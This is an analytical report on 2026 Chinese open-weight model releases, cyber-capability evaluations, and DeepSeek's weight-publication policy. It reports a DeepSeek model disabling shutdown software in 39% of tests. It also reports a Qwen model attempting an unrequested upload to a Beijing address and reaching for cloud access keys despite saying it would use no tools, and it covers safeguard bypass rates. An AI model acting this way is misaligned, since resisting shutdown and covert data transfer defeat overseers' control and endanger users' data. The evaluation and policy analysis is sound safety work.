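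The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels of difficulty from beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

The second was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even when new. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such networks. The networks also have no defenders.

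The models' safeguards barely hindered the testers, although V4 Pro occasionally refused a task. The open models were also cheaper to run than Opus 4.5. One full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with V4 Pro.

AISI has a smaller commercial stake than CAISI because none of the leading closed models in its comparison is British. The British government helped collect the Seoul commitments, so it has some interest in showing that they matter, but AISI's report covers model abilities, not whether anyone has kept a pledge.

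A gap of four to seven months gives defenders some time to repair their systems before attackers can download models with similar abilities. It also gives Zhipu an excuse, because the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models. Zhipu could cite AISI's figures to argue that the commitments never applied to GLM-5.2, even though AISI thought the model's abilities serious enough to warn about.

### Independent tests

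Concordia AI also tests models without being paid to, using a monitoring platform that tracks the risks of leading models over time with benchmarks and red-teaming. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so some of the rise may come from changes in how it measures risk. The rise is still consistent with the British and American results, because a model that gets better at refusing harmful requests can still become riskier overall if its dangerous abilities grow faster.

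Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, ran 34 tests of how DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model was safer than earlier V4 models in several of them, including scenarios involving blackmail. When warned only that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but this fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. This is encouraging for users who download the model, since they can write such an instruction themselves without relying on DeepSeek's guardrails, but they have to know that they need it.

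Fangcun describes itself as independent, and its core members come from Tsinghua University. As far as the Reuters report shows, it sells nothing that competes with DeepSeek's models. But it does testing for AI companies, including Tencent, a DeepSeek investor.

Fangcun's results were public within ten days of V4.1 Flash's release on 17 October. By then the model had been the most-used on OpenRouter for a week, handling about 33.6 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Even a fast outside test can come too late if it starts on release day, because the model may be in wide use before the results are out.

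In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an August preview of the design behind Qwen4, had tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). Cohere was running the model through a Microsoft benchmark in which an agent does a security analyst's job, and had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Just before the attempted upload, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

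Cohere's test environment blocked the upload, so no data left the machine. The behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model did the task correctly when Cohere ran the same prompt again. But Cohere pointed out that a service making 10 million calls a week could produce up to 100 such attempts.

To look for the cause, Cohere started the model on the same course of action and sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to reach an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Because Cohere had begun the command for the model, these rates don't show how often a normal user would see this behavior.

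Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was left over from training or a deliberate way of contacting Alibaba's servers. An accident seems much more likely. Models trained on large amounts of Alibaba's code would have many Alibaba addresses in their training data, and a secret channel that sends a test string in fewer than one in 100,000 calls would be a poor way to steal data.

Cohere has a clear commercial interest here, because businesses that become nervous about Qwen are potential customers. BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* describes Cohere's entry into a field in which Qwen and DeepSeek are the most popular models. The detailed rates and stated doubt about the cause make Cohere's report more credible, but another laboratory should repeat the work before anyone relies on it.

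### What tests can prove about a pledge

The Chinese commitments require red-teaming before release but set no pass mark, so CAISI's 94% figure for R1-0528 is weaker evidence of a broken pledge than it looks. DeepSeek would clearly have broken the pledge if it skipped the tests, but not clearly if it ran them, saw a very poor result and published the weights anyway. Outside testing can't distinguish the two cases, because the result would be 94% in both.

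A test could prove a breach of the Seoul commitments more easily, but only if Zhipu published thresholds that CAISI and AISI could compare their results to.

Tests are more informative about the promise to take "appropriate safety measures" when open-sourcing a model. The relevant results, from tests without guardrails, indicate that DeepSeek and Zhipu build some safety measures into the weights, because their models refuse some harmful requests, but that these measures are weak. Even these tests did not cover the worst case. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the trained refusals removed, and Concordia used V4 Pro through an API, so it could not alter the weights. DeepSeek's own policy of December 2026 requires the company to test without guardrails.

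A developer can also test honestly and miss a dangerous capability because of how the test is set up. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body, first gave GLM-5.3 an average of 0.61 points out of 16 for building exploits, well below the older GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model never submitted its work for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed how its software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, the average rose to 8.34.

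Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. The standards committee's 2024 requirements for filing a chatbot set a minimum of 1,000 test questions. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 calls, a test of that size has about a 1% chance of revealing it. A tester would need about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance. Alibaba could therefore have tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next quite thoroughly without seeing the behaviour Cohere saw.

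The timing of tests is easier to improve. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The testers found that K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 and finished the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Moonshot was not obliged to act on the results, and eleven days is a short time for testing, but the results were public while it could still have withheld the weights. By contrast, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came three weeks after Zhipu released the model.

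## How Zhipu and Alibaba decided on releases in 2026

Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks in August 2026, citing safety, but the model card it published with the weights contains no safety results. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed in November and does not appear to have cited safety. It had also kept most of its earlier Max models closed, so revenue is the more likely explanation.

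The table covers the main releases, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 for comparison.

| Model | First hosted access | Weights | Gap | Public reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | 16 to 22 June | 3 to 9 days | None known |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days | None known |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 14 days | Safety tests |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August, under another name | 26 August | A few days | None known |
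| Qwen4-Max | 11 November (limited preview) | Not published | n/a | None known |

### GLM-5.2 in June

Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June and offered it first to subscribers of its paid coding plan. A day later, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) found no weights on Hugging Face and no model card, and Zhipu's blog page for the model returned an error. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* dates the weights repository to 16 June, while Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives 22 June as the release date in *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* (2026). Subscribers therefore had the model for several days before anyone could download it. The missing blog page suggests that Zhipu was still finishing its launch rather than running safety tests.

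Zhipu had a commercial reason to publish quickly. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 a day after Anthropic cut international access to Claude Fable 5. Nobody can cut off a customer who has already downloaded the weights, which made GLM-5.2 more attractive abroad. Zhipu temporarily gave up some of that advantage when it delayed GLM-5.3 two months later.

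Moonshot also hosted Kimi K3 on its own platform before it published the weights. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* attributes Moonshot's release strategy to the company's need for revenue, visibility and computing power, and doesn't mention safety. Chinese developers were already hosting models before releasing the weights, so only part of GLM-5.3's two-week wait was unusual.

### GLM-5.3 in August

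GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the gains came from post-training, the stage in which a developer gives an existing model tasks to practise and rewards it for good results. In its model card for GLM-5.3, Zhipu wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". It gave these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
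| ExploitGym (working attacks on 869 tasks, six-hour budget) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |
| ExploitBench (how far attacks get, average over 41 tasks) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 76.5 |

GLM-5.3 was only somewhat better than GLM-5.2 at finding flaws, but it completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. In *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, the Italian technology firm noze cautions that Zhipu adjusted the six-hour budget for each model's speed, so it is not clock time. noze also points out that Zhipu does not list GPT-5.6 Sol among the models that Zhipu itself ran on ExploitGym.

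The improvement can't have been a complete surprise. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* accepts that Zhipu wanted this skill but did not intend the model's ability to build attacks to rise so much. That is plausible, but a developer that trains a model to find flaws should expect it to get better at exploiting them too.

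In the launch post that Lambert quotes, Zhipu described a three-stage release. Selected security partners would first test the model in controlled settings. Zhipu would then open the API, and finally publish the weights after completing "the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations".

In practice the stages overlapped. Subscribers to the coding plan, which starts at $18 a month, could use GLM-5.3 on the day Zhipu announced it. *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* (雷, 2026) reports that Zhipu opened the API five days later, on 19 August, at GLM-5.2's price. The controlled settings may have applied only to the riskiest uses, since eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Zhipu reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted partners.

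Zhipu also added protections to the model. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training remains when someone downloads the weights.

Zhipu announced the weights on the evening of 28 August. According to ifeng, Z.ai head Li Zixuan said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber ability. noze dates the upload to 25 August, three days before Zhipu's deadline, but it may have relied on the date Zhipu created the repository.

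### What Zhipu tested and changed

Zhipu has disclosed very little about those two weeks. Its model card details how it measured the model's abilities, including the time limits and the websites the model could reach, but gives no results for refusals, jailbreaks, biological risks or what happens when someone retrains the model.

Zhipu's published scores give no sign that the delay reduced the ability that had caused it. The launch figures for CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym reappear unchanged in the model card, as do several coding scores. Either Zhipu did not change the model enough to affect these scores, or it did not run the tests again.

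After the release, some users complained that GLM-5.3 refused more requests than GLM-5.2, and one said its refusals were exactly like Claude's. This suggests that Zhipu did strengthen the model's refusals at some point. But GLM-5.2 dates from June, so Zhipu could have made the change well before 14 August. Another user replied that refusals didn't matter in an open-weight model, presumably because people can train them away.

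More refusals do not necessarily make a model safer. The security firm Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's attack tasks, so the model may refuse harmless questions and still help a competent attacker. Refusals can also hinder defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails on American models had blocked its requests.

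**Outside partners.** Zhipu worked with outside experts mostly to find flaws in software. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that the company had worked with more than ten security teams since GLM-5.2, including Tsinghua University, the security company Qi-Anxin and Tencent's Xuanwu laboratory. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, and began submitting the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases.

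This work is valuable to defenders, but it tested other people's software, not whether GLM-5.3 was safe to publish. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners also took part in the two-week evaluation, but does not name them or give their findings. In its application form, which Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* reproduces, Zhipu invited organisations working in "AI, cybersecurity, research, and technology" to apply.

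Zhipu doesn't mention the Seoul commitments, the Chinese commitments or any regulator in the model card, Li's statement or the passages of the launch post that Lambert quotes. The omission of Seoul is odd, because Zhipu did much of what the pledge asks for when it noticed a dangerous ability, held back the weights and ran more tests. But it didn't name a threshold or explain how far below it GLM-5.3 was, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied the Seoul rule or simply decided to be careful.

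### GLM-5.3-Flash

On 26 August, two days before it announced the GLM-5.3 weights, Zhipu published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported that Zhipu released the Flash weights when it confirmed that the model was Ox Alpha, which it had been testing anonymously.

The anonymous test gave Zhipu a few days of hosted use before publication, but its main benefit was probably publicity. Brand and Lambert (2026) describe in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* how Zhipu offered the model free on OpenRouter and another platform, and how people spent days guessing who had made it. Users didn't know whose model Ox Alpha was, which fits badly with the Chinese commitments, in which Zhipu promised to tell the public about its models' limits and risks.

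The quick release of Flash would support Zhipu's safety explanation if Flash were much worse at cyberattacks than GLM-5.3. Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3 gives no cyber scores for Flash, so it doesn't show whether this is true. According to Forkast, Flash scored 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. That is about halfway between GLM-5.2 (81.0) and GLM-5.3 (88.2). If Flash's cyber ability rose along with its coding ability, as GLM-5.3's did, it also needed careful testing.

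Flash, which Zhipu had not publicly delayed for safety, was also downloaded more than GLM-5.3. By 2 September, Flash had 441,348 downloads on Hugging Face and GLM-5.3 had 94,403, according to noze, so Flash made up more than four-fifths of the two models' early downloads.

### Why Zhipu may have waited

Safety probably played a real part in the delay. The delay followed a large rise in the model's ability to build attacks, and Zhipu lost some time in a market where models quickly become outdated. Lambert estimates that Zhipu normally releases a finished model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights before. But Zhipu's sacrifice was modest, because the gap was only 5 to 11 days longer than for GLM-5.2 and three days longer than for Kimi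 K3.

Revenue is a weaker explanation for the delay itself. Zhipu gets most of its income from its API and platform, and the delay let it sell API access to GLM-5.3 for nine days without competition from other hosts. But a company mainly interested in exclusive sales would have waited much longer.

The licence is better evidence of a commercial motive. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, but for GLM-5.3 it added the security review for very large hosts, and Zhipu decides what the review involves. The requirement covers the large cloud companies that could undercut Zhipu's API but exempts small hosts, even those with poor safeguards. If Zhipu were mainly worried about misuse, it would make more sense to start with the small hosts.

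A shortage of computing power would have been a reason to release the weights sooner. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when demand for Kimi K3 exceeded what it could serve, and Interconnected expects Moonshot to need other companies to host the model. Zhipu could have eased any similar shortage by releasing the weights on 14 August.

Zhipu's concern for its reputation abroad is harder to separate from concern for safety. According to Axios, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, and a visible delay might help Zhipu look responsible. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such cyber skills would significantly speed up threats, and he linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI competes with Zhipu, but its criticism gave Zhipu a reason to show that it was taking precautions, and warnings about a model's hacking ability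 also help advertise the model.

Official pressure may also explain the delay. Earlier that summer, the commerce ministry had discussed limits on the most advanced models with Zhipu and others. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts saw a possible change in regulation as GLM-5.2 and similar models approached the frontier. Zhipu may have wanted to show officials that it could manage the risk itself. There is no public evidence that anyone in government asked for the delay.

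### What a two-week delay can achieve

Delaying a release for testing is most useful if the results can change the decision. Zhipu announced that the weights would follow "in two weeks" before it had finished its evaluation, and it met that deadline. In its launch post, Zhipu made publication conditional on the evaluations but did not state which results would lead it to wait longer or keep the weights closed. DeepSeek went further in December by writing down conditions for withholding weights.

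Even when publication is certain, two weeks allow for some useful work:

- **Repairs to the model.** A developer can strengthen refusals, which is easier before thousands of people have copies. Zhipu's repairs, if it made any, did not hold up well. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time.
- **A head start for defenders.** Alongside the model, Zhipu launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Maintainers of open-source software could use it before attackers had their own copies of the model. But two weeks is very little time to repair hundreds of serious flaws and get users to install the updates.
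- **Outside tests.** The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot opened the hosted service. Zhipu's API was open to everyone for nine days before the weights came out, so a similar assessment of GLM-5.3 could have appeared in time.

The delay also kept a new level of ability from people who wanted to run a model without supervision. Kimi K3 was already available to download, but in the joint tests it could not run code of its choice on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. GLM-5.3 scored far above Kimi K3 on that benchmark.

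Still, two weeks adds little to the lag between open and closed models on cyber ability, which Britain's AI Security Institute estimates at four to seven months. When Zhipu announced the model, it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used it once the weights were public. Anthropic's warning in October rested largely on the same point, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Lambert argues that safeguards on the hosted service barely matter if the weights will be released anyway. This seems right for a skilled attacker after 28 August, but it undervalues the time defenders gain before then.

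### Qwen4-Max and Alibaba's closed flagships

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, after a limited preview that began on 11 November. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and is available through Alibaba's API and apps. Deccan Chronicle reported that Alibaba promised to make smaller versions available soon.

Alibaba made safety part of the launch. Stan reports that it kept training data on defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but removed data meant to improve attack skills. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But Stan's account of the launch post does not connect these measures to the closed weights.

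Removing attack data from training is one of the few precautions that still work after someone downloads a model. An attacker can undo refusals with a fairly small amount of retraining, but has to teach the model any skill it never learned. The protection is only partial, because Alibaba kept data on finding flaws, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 became much better at building attacks after training aimed at finding flaws. Alibaba announced this precaution for a model nobody can download, but the smaller Qwen4 models would benefit more if Alibaba trains them on the same filtered data.

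Stan contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships whose weights were open. Among the Max models, Alibaba's largest, this is true only of Qwen3.8-Max:

| Model | Weights |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
| Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Published in part, under a custom licence |
| Qwen4-Max | Closed |

*Alibaba expands Qwen3 family* reported that Qwen3-Max's weights were unavailable, like those of Alibaba's other Max models, including Qwen2.5-Max. The Decoder also described Qwen3-Max as not open source. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* found that Alibaba had kept all its top-tier models closed since late 2025.

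Qwen3.8-Max was only a partial exception. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the downloadable version handles only text and lacks the hosted model's million-token context window (the amount of material it can take in at once). Forkast reports that businesses selling access to the model or building AI assistants on it must negotiate a commercial agreement once their revenue passes $50 million. Given Alibaba's record, Brand and Lambert were right to call its decision to release its biggest model surprising.

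### Why Alibaba may have kept Qwen4-Max closed

Revenue best explains this history. Alibaba kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed well before open models had anything like GLM-5.3's cyber ability, so fear of cyberattacks is unlikely to have been the reason then. Interconnected describes a business model in which only Alibaba's cloud offers the most advanced Qwen model. Smaller open models attract developers, and those who need the best model have to pay Alibaba.

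Alibaba's pricing supports this reading. It charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, 40% less than the listed price of Qwen3.7-Max. If it published the weights, other cloud companies could compete for the same customers without paying to train the model. Other Chinese developers also have a commercial reason to keep their models closed. Moonshot technicians told a writer for The Strategist who visited China in May 2026 that their research team favoured openness, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models.

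Official pressure may explain why Qwen3.8-Max was different. Alibaba promised on 19 July to open it, around the time Xi Jinping gave a speech in favour of "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference. According to The Strategist, the speech was the likely reason, though the slogan could also cover software, data and research. Under a statement from the same conference, governments should respect companies' own choices, so Alibaba could keep its next flagship closed without openly defying anyone.

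Officials could also have discouraged Alibaba from publishing the weights of Qwen4-Max. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, enough that Alibaba would have had to register it with the commerce ministry first. This looks like a minor obstacle, since DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly completed the process quickly.

Computing power doesn't explain much about these release decisions. Alibaba owns a large cloud business, so it has less need than Moonshot for other companies to host its models. If Alibaba were short of capacity, publishing the weights would help by letting other companies run the models.

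Concern for its reputation abroad should have made Alibaba more willing to publish Qwen4-Max's weights. In October, Cohere had reported that an open Qwen model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Foreign companies worried about their data would prefer to run Qwen4-Max on their own machines, because using the hosted service means sending every request to Alibaba. Closed weights also keep the model off the independent platforms through which many American businesses use Chinese AI. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that, in one payment company's data, 6.1% of businesses that spend money on AI paid for such platforms in July, up from 4.5% in January.

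Safety concerns may have influenced how Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max, but there is little reason to think they determined its release decision. If Alibaba had found the model too dangerous to publish, it would have had good reason to say so, because that sounds better than wanting to sell more cloud services.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | GLM-5.3's delay | Qwen4-Max's closed weights |
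|---|---|---|
| Safety | The same safety tests on the 14 August version and the published weights; cyber scores for Flash | A test result that Alibaba judged too dangerous for open weights |
| Revenue | API sales before and after 28 August; records of who had to pass the licence's security review | Whether Alibaba publishes the weights once it has a better model to sell |
| Computing power | Limits on new customers during the delay | Limits on new customers after launch |
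| Reputation abroad | Whether Zhipu also delays risky models that attract little foreign attention | Whether Alibaba offers foreign customers private copies |
| Official pressure | A request from a ministry, or a condition it set | An export registration that officials refused or delayed |

If Alibaba let large customers pay to run Qwen4-Max on their own servers, it would be hard to argue that the weights were too dangerous to leave its control, although giving them to a known customer under contract is still safer than releasing them publicly.

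Zhipu's own test results would be the simplest evidence. It could publish refusal rates and the success rates of attacks on its safeguards without explaining how to carry them out. An improvement in the results between 14 and 28 August would be good evidence that Zhipu used the delay to make the model safer.

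## DeepSeek's December 2026 rules for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek wrote down the conditions under which it will keep a model's weights closed, which Zhipu had not done when it delayed GLM-5.3. If a new model matches the leading closed models in a dangerous area such as cyberattacks, DeepSeek may publish the weights only after its own analysis finds that the model stays safely below a red line. The main weakness is that DeepSeek rates each model against its rivals' released models, so a model it has to withhold one year could qualify for publication the next without becoming any safer.

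The 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* appeared in the Transparency Center section of DeepSeek's website. A day later, ifeng reported that the document was gone but gave no reason. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the text, or to calm developers who feared it was giving up on open models. By early December, the company had not said it was dropping the policy or announced any release decision under it.

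### From testing to release

DeepSeek begins by promising to keep publishing weights. It then requires separate assessment and approval for hosted service and for open weights, so a model cleared for its website is not automatically cleared for download.

In each channel, DeepSeek looks at four kinds of risk:

- **Cyberattack:** the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological harm:** it could make such weapons easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use.
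- **Harmful manipulation:** it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway individuals whose decisions have major consequences.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to steer, change or shut down the model. ChinaTechNews reports that this includes models that copy or improve themselves.

The model gets a separate rating in each domain but no rating for its overall ability, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Separate ratings matter because a model with mediocre average scores can still be unusually good at hacking.

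For a model whose weights it wants to publish, DeepSeek would go through roughly these steps:

1. Test what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives deception as DeepSeek's example: a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to is a different case from one that does both.
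2. Repeat the tests without guardrails, since people who download the model won't have them.
3. Compare the results in each domain with the strongest open model and with a set of leading closed models.
4. Assign one of three tiers, L1 to L3, in each domain.
5. Meet the conditions for that tier.
6. Publish a model card with the weights.

| Tier | Position in the domain | Conditions for publishing weights |
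|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without guardrails; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; approval by the ethics committee |

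ifeng lists testing without guardrails as a condition for L2, while TechNode and 刘 report that it applies to every model DeepSeek plans to publish. The broader rule makes more sense, because an L1 download has no guardrails either. DeepSeek only has to *consider* a staged release, so it could publish an L2 model's weights on launch day if the committee agreed.

If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it won't go ahead with the release. It can then pause, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The rule is not limited to one tier, so DeepSeek could also use it to stop an L1 release.

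### The red lines and where they come from

DeepSeek takes its red lines from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published jointly by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five red lines across the four domains, probably because chemical and biological weapons have one each. The framework defines the risks by the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the abilities that make the harm possible.

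In a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, the environment might be a rented server with internet access and hacking tools, the source of the threat might be a criminal gang, and the ability might be the model's skill at breaking into defended networks. A company that hosts the model has some influence over all three, because it can restrict the tools, close the gang's account and train the model differently. A company that publishes the weights has to assume that a gang will get them and run them on whatever equipment it likes. The company can then change only the model's abilities and its willingness to use them, and the gang can undo much of the change in willingness by retraining the model.

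The red-line analysis feeds into a wider estimate of risk. For each type of harm, DeepSeek records how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much the model adds to existing risk (its marginal contribution), and how much it adds to a risk that builds up over many releases (its cumulative contribution). Recording the cumulative contribution is the policy's best protection against a long series of releases that each seem harmless.

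Concordia AI co-wrote the framework and also tested V4 Pro for DeepSeek in November. It helps somewhat to have a tester who understands the red lines well. But a mistake in Concordia's view of, say, biological risk could affect both the standard and the test, so DeepSeek would do well to hire a second evaluator for any L3 model.

### Who makes the decision

An internal AI ethics committee oversees the policy, reviews major changes to it, and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee must approve the publication of weights for any model rated L2 or L3. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Seven is also the minimum under China's 2023 ethics rules for such committees.

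The committee's members come from DeepSeek's management and from its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. They may invite outside experts when necessary but don't have to, so a committee made up entirely of employees could approve an L3 release. Some of those employees would work for the teams that built the model or want to launch it.

DeepSeek has tried to limit this conflict by making its testing teams independent of the teams that manage releases. That should make it harder for a product manager to influence a test result, but it does less to stop a committee from deciding that an uncomfortable result is acceptable, particularly when investors are waiting for the next model. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce such rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

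### What still works after the upload

DeepSeek describes three layers of protection. The first is the model's training, in which DeepSeek checks and filters the data, then trains the model to behave safely. The second is guardrails on the hosted service. The third applies to open weights and consists mainly of model cards, technical reports where appropriate, and licence and usage terms that cover the four kinds of risk. After a release, DeepSeek also follows public research about the model and accepts reports of problems.

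Only the training does much to stop someone who has downloaded the weights and wants to cause harm. The licence terms are also hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's usual MIT licence, which does not ban using a model for cyberattacks or weapons. Unless DeepSeek adds such terms to future licences, the licence will add nothing to the safety of its open models.

The model card that DeepSeek promises for every general-purpose model it releases could make more difference. The card must state that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, list the risks covered, and summarise the test results (including those from outside testers), the main conclusions and the reasons for the release. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, outsiders will get safety results for each model on the day it is released. Very few of the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted came with such results.

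### A worked example

In this invented example, DeepSeek finishes a model in January 2027 that is ordinary in three domains and exceptional at cyberattacks. Scores out of 100 measure how well each model does on a set of dangerous tasks. DeepSeek has set no numerical limits, so a real rating would rely on several tests and some judgement.

| Domain | Strongest open model | Leading closed models | DeepSeek's new model | Tier |
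|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 58 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 78 | 61 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 55 | 70 | 48 | L1 |

DeepSeek assesses the hosted service first. Its filters stop most attempts to use the model for attacks, and staff can close the accounts of people who keep trying. The testers judge the remaining risk acceptable, so DeepSeek launches the model on its website and API.

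DeepSeek can only publish a model's weights as a whole, so the L3 rating for cyberattacks determines whether it can publish them, even though the other three areas are safe. Suppose the relevant red line is the ability to let an amateur take over a well-defended company network, and the model does this in three of ten attempts without guardrails. The model is then over the red line, so there is no safety margin to record and DeepSeek has to keep the weights closed.

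DeepSeek could also train a version without data on how to build attacks. If that version scored 70, it would be L2 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek could publish it if the red-line analysis went well, the safeguards were strong enough and the committee approved.

Now suppose DeepSeek leaves the original model unchanged while its rivals advance:

| Date | Strongest open model (cyber) | Leading closed models (cyber) | DeepSeek's model (cyber) | Tier |
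|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| July 2027 | 79 | 92 | 82 | L2 |
| January 2028 | 90 | 97 | 82 | L1 |

In these invented figures, open models take about six months to come close to closed ones, which fits the British estimate for cyber abilities. By January 2028 the model is L1 in all four domains, assuming rivals' abilities have not declined in the other three. DeepSeek could then publish the weights after an ordinary safety assessment, without a red-line analysis or a committee vote.

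But the model would still take over the defended network in three of ten attempts. The red line is unchanged, but DeepSeek no longer has to check whether the model crosses it. Someone at the company could still decide that the risk was unacceptable, but the L1 conditions would give them no particular reason to assess it.

### The case for comparing models with their rivals

The argument for relative tiers is that withholding a model achieves little if a better one is already available. In January 2028, a criminal who wanted to attack the company network would download the open model that scored 90 rather than DeepSeek's weaker one. Withholding DeepSeek's model would barely hinder the criminal, but researchers and businesses would lose a model they could run themselves.

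Defenders would also lose something if weights were withheld. DeepSeek argues that open weights let security teams run a model on their own machines, adapt it to their systems and avoid depending on a single provider. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach. If attackers already have an equally good model, publishing another one might well help defenders more than attackers.

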